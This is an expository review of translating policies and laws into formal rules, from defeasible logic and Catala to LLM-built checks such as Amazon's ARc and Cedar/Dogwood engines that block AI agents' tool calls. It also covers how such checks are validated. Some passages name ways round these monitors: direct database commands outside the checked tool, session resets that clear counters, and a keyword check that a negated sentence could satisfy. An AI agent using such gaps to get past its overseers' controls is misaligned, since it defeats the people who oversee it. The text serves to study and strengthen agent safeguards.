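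Writing exceptions into a rule's formula becomes awkward when they are spread over several documents or have exceptions of their own. A privacy law might require a company to erase a record when the customer asks, unless a court has ordered the company to keep it. Somebody has to rewrite the formula for every new exception. Classical logic also requires proof that no exception applies before one can conclude that the company must erase the record, and a company can rarely prove that no court order exists.

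A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stated exception applies. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early program built from such rules. The act, passed in 1981, defines who is a British citizen. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months in 1983, without help from a legal expert. Her translation has about 500 rules, written in an extended version of the logic on which the programming language Prolog is based.

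The program handles exceptions with *negation as failure*: "not Q" counts as true if every attempt to prove Q fails. The company's rules would look like this:

```
deletion d needs approval
if d deletes a customer record
and not [the law requires d]

the law requires d
if the customer has asked for d
and not [a court has ordered the company to keep the record]
```

If the program's only fact is that d deletes a customer record, it derives that d needs approval. Adding the fact that the customer asked for the deletion removes that conclusion, and then adding the fact that there is a court order restores it. In classical logic, adding facts never removes a conclusion.

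Whether this is safe depends on which fact is missing. The agent wastes a little time asking for an approval it doesn't need if nobody has recorded the customer's request. But if nobody has recorded the court order, the agent deletes evidence without asking anyone. For the second exception, the company should require somebody to confirm that there is no order.

Sergot and colleagues knew about this weakness. They wrote that negation as failure is appropriate only if it is reasonable to assume that anything unknown is false, and that in law it is notoriously hard to find every provision that might matter. Their clearest example is the clause on abandoned babies. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled there, "unless the contrary is shown". If the program has no information about the parents, it cannot prove that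 either of them qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does, treats the contrary as shown, and refuses citizenship to the babies the clause was meant to protect. The clause requires evidence that the parents do not qualify, which is more than a lack of evidence that they do. Sergot and colleagues got around the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only after someone had identified both parents.

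Writing the rules also exposed gaps in the act. The act does not state when a person becomes a citizen, so Sergot and colleagues assumed that it happens at birth, or for an abandoned baby on the day somebody finds it. The act also does not cover a baby who becomes a citizen because the parents are unknown, but whose parents are later found to be foreigners who had never settled in the country. Sergot and colleagues nevertheless found fewer unclear passages than they had expected, and could usually tell what the drafters had intended.

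The translation itself was also difficult. Some clauses depend on whether a person would have become a citizen if they had not died, and each needed extra rules that were laborious to write. For vague conditions, the program gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Later sections of the act also repeatedly forced changes to earlier rules. The program first treated "parent" as a permanent relation, but under the act a man can become a child's legal father by marrying the mother after the birth, so every rule that mentioned parents needed a date. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to this trial and error, and no rigorous way to show that the finished rules match the act. Two teams that translate the same statute can therefore end up with different rules.

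The program was tested on only a limited number of cases and was never meant for real use. It is good evidence that a long statute can be turned into a working program, but weaker evidence that the program gives the right answer in unusual cases.

Catala is a newer programming language for laws such as those on taxes and benefits. According to *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a testing tool for Catala, such laws typically consist of a base case and exceptions scattered through the text. A programmer can write the base case and each exception separately, next to the legal passage it comes from, so that a lawyer can compare the code with the law. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of picking one. In the company's case, somebody would then have to decide between the customer's request and the court order.

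*Catala* (2021) reports a translation of the entire calculation of French family benefits, which also runs as an online simulator. Families received these benefits whatever their income until a 2015 reform reduced the amount for wealthy households. Catala handles such reforms well because a programmer can add one as an exception without changing the older rule. But a benefits office calculates an amount from facts about a family, whereas a monitor for an AI agent also has to track the order of events. The full set of deletion rules needs a logic that can express both exceptions and the order of events.

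| Kind of rule | Logic it needs | What a simpler logic loses |
|---|---|---|
| A manager must approve each deletion | Predicate logic | Without variables for things, an approval of one deletion can count for another |
| The approval must come before the deletion | LTL with an operator for the past | Without time, an approval after the deletion is good enough |
| The approval must still be in force | LTL with "since" | With only "once", a withdrawn approval still counts |
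| Someone must restore the record within an hour | Metric temporal logic | With plain "eventually", there is no deadline |
| What to do after a violation | A logic of conditional obligation, or a separate monitor for each rule | In one combined formula, the rule is redundant or causes a contradiction |
| Exceptions that may have exceptions | Defeasible rules | In classical logic, somebody must prove that no exception applies before the rule does |

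## Language models that turn policies into enforceable rules

In 2025 and 2026, companies and research groups built systems in which a language model translates a whole policy document from English into formal rules, and ordinary software then applies them. Some of these systems check what a chatbot tells people about a policy, while others block an agent's actions.

### Checking a chatbot's answers

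Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) are for companies whose chatbots answer questions about rules, such as who gets a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the service with an invented price list for a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
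- Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost 60 cents, in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor finally spends.

ARc first splits the document into passages. A language model then extracts types, variables and rules from each passage. For the park, one variable is isLowSeason, which is true or false and comes with a description in English. One rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee if isLowSeason is true. If the output contains an error that a program can detect, such as bad syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again.

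Because the model handles each passage separately, it may use different names for the same thing or the same name for different things. ARc therefore compares the variables' meanings using numerical representations called embeddings. It merges variables with similar meanings and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. This step could introduce new errors. If the embeddings for "approved by a manager" and "approved by a deputy manager" were close, merging the two variables would let deputies approve deletions.

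The rules contain no ∀ or ∃, because An and colleagues think that policies written for people lack complex quantification. The deletion rule would have three true-or-false variables, all about the one deletion under discussion:

(customerRecord ∧ deletionAllowed) → approvedByManager

A person can then check the rules. The service warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and it shows each rule both in logic and in English with a fixed "if … then" form. The reviewer can write test questions with the expected verdicts, or have a solver generate scenarios to judge. Reading every rule is a lot of work for a long document. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

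When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, which may look different as long as they mean the same. By default, ARc continues only if all three agree. The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy. These are the main verdicts, with examples for the deletion rule:

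| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premises | "No manager has approved deleting this customer record, so the agent may not delete it." |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them | "No manager has approved deleting this customer record, so the agent may delete it." |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "A manager approved it, so the agent may delete it." (The rule does not make approval sufficient.) |
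| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | "Since the agent may delete this customer record without approval, …" |
| Translation ambiguous | The three translations disagree | "They signed off on it, so it can go." |
| No translation | The schema has no variables for the claim | "Deleted records still take up disk space." |

In the park example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. That is correct without credits, because the $37.50 fee falls to $22.50 after the discount, and the processing fee and tax bring it to $35.75. With credits, the discount shrinks and the fee comes to $38.125, but the visitor can pay $15 of that with credits that cost $9, which brings the total to about $35.34 including tax. Two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted the chatbot's answer on the assumption that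 the smaller discount made credits a bad deal. ARc returned "satisfiable", along with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they do not.

ARc's verdict is better, but its formula lacks the ∃ needed to express the visitor's question. The visitor asked whether they *can* get in, while the formula expresses whether they *do* get in, which depends on whether they buy credits. ARc would therefore give the correct answer, "Yes, $35.40 is enough", the same verdict as the wrong one. To express "can", the formula would have to mean that there is some number of credits with which the visitor gets in.

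### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 question-answer pairs from a public collection about policy documents. The answer was correct in 377 of them. Most of the other 186 were correct answers that the researchers had mechanically altered to make them wrong, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". Nobody had vetted the policy rules. ARc judged each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

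ARc approved 179 answers, of which 169 were correct and 10 were incorrect. Since 1,131 of the decisions concerned correct answers, its recall was 14.9%. Bos and Markert's theorem prover also had low recall in 2005, when it proved only about 6% of the true entailments.

The headline figure is a "soundness" of 99.4%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, so a reader might expect 99.4% of ARc's approvals to be correct. An and colleagues define the word differently:

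soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

Of the answers that ARc approved, 5.6% were wrong. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and one that approved a random 3% of the answers in this test would score about 99%, even though a third of its approvals would be wrong.

An and colleagues say they chose this measure because of feedback from customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that the measure rewards a system for abstaining, and they report recall alongside it for that reason. The measure makes sense for an operator who expects a certain number of mistakes a day. A passenger who sees that an answer about a refund is "valid" needs the other number, the share of approvals that are wrong:

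| Method | Soundness | Recall | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 179 | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 344 | 7.8% |
| Three language model judges, all must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 396 | 7.6% |
| One language model judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 of 671 | 7.3% |

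By this measure, ARc is only a little more reliable than a language model that reads the policy and gives its opinion, and it approves far fewer correct answers. Each question appears three times, so the 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four questions, which makes the exact share uncertain.

The table also shows that requiring three translations to agree cut the number of approvals almost in half. If 7.8% of the remaining 179 approvals had still been wrong, about 14 would have been wrong and soundness would have been 99.2%. Most of the gain in soundness therefore comes from approving less often, and a smaller part from catching bad translations. Comparing translations cannot catch a mistake that all three models make.

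The low recall matters less if the chatbot can revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, a model revised rejected answers using ARc's feedback, and the share of answers that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Only ARc checked the answers, so the increase does not show how many of the new approvals were correct.

Better evidence for ARc comes from 14 questions in the public collection that the documents do not answer, so a system should never approve an answer to them. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc had approved an answer to one of the 14. The panel of three model judges had approved answers to nine, and three methods that rely on a single model had approved answers to all 14.

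### An airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also tried ARc on Ryanair's refund policy, before and after a person had vetted the rules. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The language model translated the statement and the exception as two separate rules:

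(flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬refund

deniedBoarding → refund

Like the conflict between the deletion and retention rules, this contradiction appears only when a case falls under both rules. When a test question described a passenger covered by both, ARc returned "impossible" and listed the two rules, so the reviewer could see what to repair. In a language with defeasible rules, the exception could have overridden the general statement.

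Of the 62 test items, 44 were correct. Before a reviewer vetted the rules, ARc approved 11 of the correct items (25%) and two of the others. After several hours of vetting, it approved 20 of the correct items (45.5%) and none of the others. The reviewer had already run some of these tests while revising the rules and had held back only about a third, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

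Part of the work was settling questions that the document leaves open. According to the document, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew. Somebody at the airline would still have to decide this even with a better translator.

### Blocking an agent's actions

An agent can delete a record without making any claim that ARc could check. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a June 2026 paper by Adam Mondl, Matthew Maisel and John Brock, describes a pipeline that uses Cedar, Amazon's policy language, to write rules for the actions themselves.

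A program first builds the schema from the definitions of the agent's tools, which list the inputs each tool accepts. A rule therefore cannot refer to a tool that does not exist. A language model then reads the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy, and proposes Cedar rules. Ordinary software checks the syntax, compares the rules with the schema, and looks for contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another language model judges whether the rules match the English. The first model revises its rules in response to both sets of comments.

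Mondl, Maisel and Brock tested the pipeline on a policy for an agent that works with medical records. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) had produced the policy with the help of language models in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, and had coded 23 of its 88 rules by hand. The pipeline received all 88 and covered more of them than the handwritten code did, though Mondl and colleagues do not count how many. The comparison makes the handwritten code look less complete than it was, because Hong and colleagues had set aside 31 of the 88 as background information, demands on the wider system, or rules that made no sense for the available tools.

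The handwritten code also contributed to the pipeline's result. Claude Opus 4.7 translated further checks from Hong and colleagues' software into Cedar, because nobody could have derived those checks from the policy text. Of the 29 Cedar rules that blocked something in the test, 15 came from the policy and 14 from that software.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted the runs in which the rules would have blocked at least one action. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, the rules would have blocked an action in all 99 where a user was trying to manipulate the agent and in 253 of the 259 on ordinary tasks, such as ordering a medication.

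They take the high rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. A block rate can show this, because rules that forbid more things will block more runs. But it cannot show that the blocks were right, because a policy engine that blocks every write would score 100%, just as a version of ARc that approves nothing would have perfect soundness. Checking whether the blocks were right would require comparing the blocked actions with the policy.

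The published rules show that the blocks are mixed. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require that before any write, the agent restate who the patient is and the user confirm. The policy includes both requirements, so many of the blocks may be correct. In a live run, the agent could have asked for confirmation and continued, but these runs were recorded, so the agent could not respond to a block.

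Another rule is stricter than the policy. When an agent is about to enter the same information twice, the policy requires it to ask whether the user wants a new entry. The Cedar rule forbids the second entry because the recordings showed no sign of such a confirmation. If a nurse got the same pulse reading twice in one session, the agent could not record the second one.

A third rule may be too weak. It allows a prescription only if the user has confirmed that allergies were checked. The software that sets the variable for this confirmation looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's messages, so a user who writes "I haven't checked her allergies" might unlock the prescription. Cedar's tools cannot detect this error because it is outside the formula.

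### Whether blocked agents still finish their tasks

Hong and colleagues tested handwritten checks on live agents, measuring usefulness as well as safety. Besides the medical agent, they tested one for airline customers and a voice assistant for cars. Most checks were simple. For example, the software confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer before the airline agent cancels it.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
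|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks switched on, the software rejected every call that would have broken a coded rule, yet the agents completed more tasks. The differences for the airline agent may be due to chance, since it had only 50 tasks, but those for the other two agents are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest, based on the recordings, that agents completed more tasks because each blocked call returns a message explaining which rule it would have broken, and the agent can often then find a permitted way to finish.

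Newer models probably break such rules less often than GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. The finding about usefulness should hold for longer, but it applies to rules that people wrote and tested. A language model may write more rules like the one about repeated entries, which no second attempt can satisfy. The obvious next experiment is to run the Cedar rules with a live agent on the same 300 medical tasks and count how many it completes.

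### Approving the target before the policy exists

The critics in the Cedar pipeline have no precise target to compare the rules with. The software checks only for general faults, and the language model's output is only an opinion. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) therefore build a target first and have a reviewer approve it piece by piece.

The example is an app that a musician uses to share an album. Band members and the producer may download any track, except that nobody may download a track under embargo. The app denies any request that the written policy does not mention. A language model turns each sentence of the policy into a small condition, such as "the track is not under embargo", and a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects it.

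A program calculates a floor and a ceiling from the approved conditions. The floor is the set of requests that the policy must allow. In this example, those are requests by a band member or the producer to download tracks that are not under embargo. The ceiling is the set of all requests that the policy may allow. Here the two are the same, because the text rules out every other request. If a text doesn't settle whether some requests are allowed, they lie between the floor and the ceiling, and the policy may allow or deny them.

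A model writes the policy only after that. A solver then checks that the policy allows everything in the floor and nothing above the ceiling. If the policy omits the embargo, the solver returns an example in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the system prompts the model to tighten the policy. If the policy denies something in the floor, the system prompts the model to loosen it.

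The early review matters because later checks can't detect some errors. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, such as "band member", without recording which band. Members of any band could then download the album. The solver would not detect this error, because the floor, the ceiling and the policy would all use the same schema.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements with known correct policies. It produced an equivalent policy for 178 of them, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It produced no policy in three cases. The other 19 policies all met their approved targets, so the mistakes were in the targets. Of those 19 targets, 17 were wrong in the dangerous direction, requiring the policy to allow requests that it should have denied.

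They have not yet tested the system with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have caught. The requirements were also easier than real ones because a language model wrote them from exact specifications, which made them more explicit than most company rules.

### Rules over sequences of actions

The medical rules needed extra software to remember whether the user had confirmed a write, because Cedar has no memory of earlier events. Its extension Dogwood can express such conditions directly. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a translator for it and gives the example of a bank that requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500. Adapted to the deletion rule and slightly simplified, the result would be:

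```
permit (principal, action == "delete_customer_record", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h "request_approval"::response{
        input.record_id:  context.input.record_id,
        output.approved:  true
    }
};
```

The rule permits a deletion if an approval request returned "approved: true" in the past 24 hours. The condition on record_id prevents an approval for one record from authorizing the deletion of another. The rule omits the words "by a manager", so the approval tool has to send the request only to a manager.

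The rule also lets the agent use the same approval twice. If somebody restores the record within 24 hours, the agent can delete it again. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to limit each approval to one use. It uses the operator "since" to allow the action only if no such action has been completed since the latest approval.

Before translating anything, the translator splits the document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express, a step the Cedar pipeline lacks. Otherwise the model might force such a rule into Dogwood and produce a translation that passes every check but enforces the wrong thing. The user receives the translated rules, each next to its English sentence, and a list of the rejected ones. AWS warns that validation does not confirm that a policy matches what its author meant.

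The bank wants to block a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. "Transferred" could mean completed or attempted transfers. The translator chose attempted transfers, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. But if attempts count even when the engine blocks them, an agent that mistakenly tries to transfer $60,000 uses up the whole limit, and the engine then blocks every transfer for the next 12 hours. A company that wants a different result has to say so in the English rule.

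The program that calls the engine controls when a new session starts, and Dogwood then discards all earlier events. For the deletion rule, this only means the agent needs a new approval. But it weakens a limit of three transfers, because the count returns to zero. AWS therefore warns that such a limit does not protect against a caller determined to get around it.

Some rules, such as a ban on complaints that contain a Social Security number, depend on the meaning of a text. For these, Dogwood calls a detector and blocks the complaint if the detector's confidence is at least 0.2, unless the policy sets another threshold. The detector can be wrong even though the rule is exact. ShieldAgent, a research system, gives language models a larger role. As Hong and colleagues describe it, a model retrieves the relevant rules for each action and carries out the checks. This lets ShieldAgent apply vaguely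 worded rules, but it cannot guarantee that a rule holds because the model can misjudge a case.

### What a rule on tool calls cannot reach

Hong and colleagues identified 126 requirements on the behaviour of their three agents and found no way to enforce 33 of them with ordinary code. Many of these are about what the agent says, such as that a medical assistant should stay neutral or that an airline agent should not invent facts. The Cedar pipeline has the same gap, with no rules for four of the policy's eight sections. Once an agent has permission to read a patient's record, it can reveal the contents in a chat message without calling another tool. A check on answers, such as ARc, can catch a false statement about a policy but does not assess tone or tact.

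A policy engine also cannot make an agent do anything. It can stop an agent from deleting a record, but it cannot enforce "The agent must delete a customer's record when the customer asks." AWS's translator therefore rejects a rule that tells the agent to black out Social Security numbers before it stores a note, because the engine could only block the agent from storing the note.

Other requirements call for judgement. AWS gives the example that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest, which doesn't specify an action that an engine could block. Sometimes a company can replace such a rule with a cruder one. In Hong and colleagues' study, an airline does not want its agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. The researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's message is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce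 that, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I would like compensation, please".

Finally, the engine checks only the calls that pass through it. If an agent can also run its own commands on the database, it can delete a customer record without using the deletion tool, and the rule for that tool never applies.

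## Checking that the formula says what the rule says

Before an agent goes near its customer records, a company will want to know whether its formula for the deletion rule is right. The ideal test is simple to state. Call R the set of situations that the English rule allows, and F the set that the formula allows. The formula is faithful if the two sets are the same, which means that both of these hold:

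F ⊆ R (the rule allows everything that the formula allows)

R ⊆ F (the formula allows everything that the rule allows)

If F ⊆ R fails, the formula is too weak, like the version with the misplaced arrow, which allows every deletion. If R ⊆ F fails, the formula is too strict. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a formula "sound" if it is not too weak and "complete" if it is not too strict. (Amazon's 99.4% "soundness" measures something else.) Neither property is enough alone, since a formula that forbids everything is sound and one that allows everything is complete.

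*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the ideal *mutual entailment*, meaning that the rule and the formula each imply the other. No solver can test this directly, because the rule is in English, and a language model's opinion may be wrong. The paper lists open problems that researchers would have to solve to do better. Words such as "sensitive" need an agreed meaning before the comparison makes sense. The English and the formal language may need restrictions that make an automated comparison reliable. Translators should also come with a bound on how far the formula can stray from the text. Because these problems are unsolved, the checks in use today replace the rule with something easier to compare with the formula, such as a second formula, a person's reading or a list of decided cases.

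### Translating the formula back into English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a second formula. Their check works like this:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates that English into a new formula, without seeing the old one.
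4. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.

If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 66.2% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the set of rules. When a rule failed, a language model judged which translation had gone wrong, and the system redid that translation and any that depended on it, up to three times. After this repair, between 77.9% and 94.7% passed. The best result came from using GPT-5.2 to translate and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the faulty step.

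The rise is less impressive than it looks because the repair aims to make the two formulas agree, while a policy engine would use only the original. When Claude did all the work, 55% of its repairs on the traffic rules changed only the new formula and 25% redid the original. On the wildlife rules, the figures were 60% and 32%. The judgement about which step was at fault can also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 blamed the first translation for 85% of the traffic failures when it had to examine the steps in order, but for 9% when it could consider them together.

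As a separate check on meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with the English from step 2. They counted a rule as drifting if the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. Across all their repair experiments, about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 28% of those that failed. Most rules passed, so the overall drift rate was about 18%. By this measure, learning that a rule passed lowers the chance of drift only from 18% to 16%. The measure is noisy because the wording of legal texts easily causes such models to make errors, and some of the 16% may be good translations.

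### A condition that disappears in the first step

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that their check cannot see an error that affects both formulas in the same way. Suppose the rule is "Every deletion of a customer record must be approved by a manager who did not request it," and the model drops the last clause:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original formula | ∀d ∀r ((Deletes(d, r) ∧ CustomerRecord(r)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, d))) |
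| Back into English | "A manager must approve every deletion of a customer record." |
| New formula | The same as the original formula |
| Solver | The formulas are equivalent, so the rule passes |

Each step after the first is correct. The input to the solver doesn't include the English rule, so the solver can't detect that the clause is already missing from both formulas it compares.

If steps 2 and 3 were always perfect, every formula would pass, however badly it translated the rule. For example, an accurate back-translation of the formula with the misplaced arrow would be something like "For every deletion of a customer record, there is something that approved the deletion if it is a manager." A careful translator would turn this sentence back into the same faulty formula. The check catches the error only if the model makes a mistake in step 2 and writes "a manager must approve every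 deletion" instead. Models often do correct odd formulas in this way, which may be part of why passing is some evidence of faithfulness. But it also means that the check could become less useful as models get better at translating formulas.

A failed check is more informative, because it means that at least one translation went wrong. Twenty-six rules still failed after every method of repair. Amrollahi and colleagues found four patterns among them:

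| Kind of rule | What went wrong | A company rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| The schema lacks a predicate | The two translations used different substitutes | "A deputy may approve archiving," if the schema has no predicate for archiving |
| Compound conditions | The translations grouped "and" and "or" differently | "A refund requires a receipt and a manager's approval or a fault report." |
| Exceptions | The back-translation turned the exception into a positive statement, and the new formula then inverted its meaning | "No approval is necessary where the law requires erasure." |
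| Thresholds that depend on something else | The translation often dropped the dependence | "Refunds over $500 need approval, or over $200 for new customers." |

Company policies are full of such rules, so a company that uses this check should expect to examine many of them by hand. It should also examine rules that refer to one another, because the system translates each rule as if it stood alone.

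### Why agreement between formulas is weak evidence

Dai and colleagues tested round-trip checking on programming tasks, where they could run a formula against the outputs of correct programs and deliberately buggy ones. They used two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. The models wrote at least one correct formula for 39% of the tasks in an easier collection and 13% in a harder one, but the round-trip check accepted formulas for 65% and 52% of the tasks, respectively. So on the harder collection, at least three quarters of the tasks with an accepted formula had no correct formula among the models' attempts.

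Some systems take the most common of many translations, but this has a similar weakness, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Dai and colleagues therefore make the model write the formula in two artificial notations. A program builds both notations from pieces of the model's earlier attempts, so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The model then has to work out the translation twice, and the system accepts a formula only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

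This method accepted formulas for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, but a larger share of the accepted formulas were correct. In its best setting, an average of 76% of the formulas per task were correct, compared with 59% for the round trip. Using two notations did not make the errors independent, though. When both formulas were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 22% of the time on the easier tasks, compared with 25% for two formulas in ordinary notation.

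In one of their examples, the task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word. The description did not cover the case where the rotated word is empty. Eight of the model's ten formulas in one notation required the answer "no" for an empty word, while all ten in the other notation required "yes". Someone who saw only the ten unanimous formulas would have thought the model was confident and had no reason to suspect that the description was ambiguous.

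### How well people read formulas

A person who understands the rule and can read the formula can compare the two directly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods, could read such formulas. Participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in a temporal logic that restricted how their player could move. They had to decide whether *every* plan that obeyed the specification would win, whether some such plan would lose, or whether no plan could obey the specification at all.

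On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized specifications that guaranteed a win, but they usually failed to notice when one allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who checks the deletion rule this way would picture Ana approving a deletion, see that the formula allows it, and accept the formula even with the misplaced arrow.

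Expertise helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were just as confident when they were wrong. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, but the format made no detectable difference to scores. Participants preferred the English, but replacing the symbols with words may not be enough.

A later experiment at the same laboratory, with 55 people, tested whether working through examples would help. Some participants had to produce three winning plans before calling a specification valid, or one losing plan before calling it invalid. Their accuracy was 66% to 67%, not significantly different from the 62% for people who produced no plans, and they took about twice as long. Guessing would have scored 50%, because there were only two possible answers this time. One participant had a better strategy, imagining a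 robot that was trying to lose and checking whether the specification would stop it. For the deletion rule, this means asking how an agent could delete a record without a manager's approval and still satisfy the formula.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of temporal logic people misread. They surveyed students on a logic course over three years and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. In the later rounds, students misread 23% to 24% of short formulas and the researchers 15%. Writing a formula for an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers.

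Many people misread the operator U ("until"). The formula ¬delete(d) U approve(d) looks like "no deletion until approval", a rule that seems to hold if nobody ever approves or deletes anything. But U requires the approval to happen eventually, so a company that never approved or deleted the record would violate the formula. In one round, nine of the 11 students made this kind of mistake when they translated formulas into English.

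The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out G ("always"). Without it, the formula delete(d) → O approve(d) applies only to the first moment of the log, and later deletions are not checked. People reading formulas often assumed an "always" that was not there. If an engineer forgets the G and a reviewer reads the formula as if it were there, both will wrongly believe that the engine checks every deletion.

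### Deciding cases instead of reading formulas

People do better when they judge one situation at a time. Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a formula was true of a particular sequence of events, and found misconceptions in 82 of 728 answers, or 11%. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, though Greenman's participants were better trained and had fewer answers to choose from. Kuhn's untrained participants also did well when they compared controlled English with simple diagrams. People seem to struggle most with imagining everything a formula allows, and a solver can work that out for them.

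*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in this way. The user labels example sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable and, when they can, answers questions in ordinary English, so they never need to read a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the system can start with millions of candidates. Like the spurious formulas that learning programs find, a wrong formula remains if it agrees with every label.

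Cases also help with a problem that Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos describe for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Legal experts have to confirm that the formulas match the law, but they are unlikely to know the notation. They can decide cases without reading the formulas.

*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in a method for translating laws. After writing the rules, the coder personally decides a set of scenarios, runs them through the rules, and reviews any rule that leads to a different decision. Because the same person writes the rules and decides the scenarios, a misunderstanding can go unnoticed. A coder who wrongly believes that analysts can approve deletions will write that into the rule and decide the scenarios the same way. A company would do better to have the engineer write the formula and the office manager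 decide the scenarios.

### When several people translate the same law

Having a second person translate the text independently can also catch a misreading. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia did this with parts of the country's Copyright Act. They had already translated laws into defeasible rules together. In the first week, they worked alone on the sections that allow fair use of a work for purposes such as study, criticism and parody. They spent two hours agreeing on the main terms before starting on different sections in the second week.

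The researchers running the experiment then compared each pair of translations. They did so twice, before and after tidying up superficial differences such as capital letters and verb tenses:

| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4% | 0% |
| Working alone, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| After agreeing on terms | 58% | 1% |
| After agreeing on terms, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

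Three people are too few for general conclusions, and the low figures overstate the disagreement. The comparison used the text of the rules, so two equivalent rules counted as different if they were written differently. For example, one person treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into several.

Some differences in style can still affect the result. One section gives copyright owners the exclusive right to rent out certain works "other than a computer program". One translator wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is *not* a computer program. Another wrote a general rule and a separate exception for computer programs. The two versions can differ only when nobody has recorded what kind of work it is. In the logic they used, a rule applies only once somebody has established its conditions, so the single rule gives the owner no rental right in that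 case. The general rule still gives the owner the right, because nothing has triggered the exception.

### What "faithful" means when translators differ

The Copyright Act does not specify what a computer should conclude from an incomplete file, so neither translator misread it. R is not fixed for such cases, so the question of which formula matches it has no answer. The translators also had to make choices about vague words and overlapping sections, and in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people once saw this work as largely a literal translation of law into code, and that recent research questions that view.

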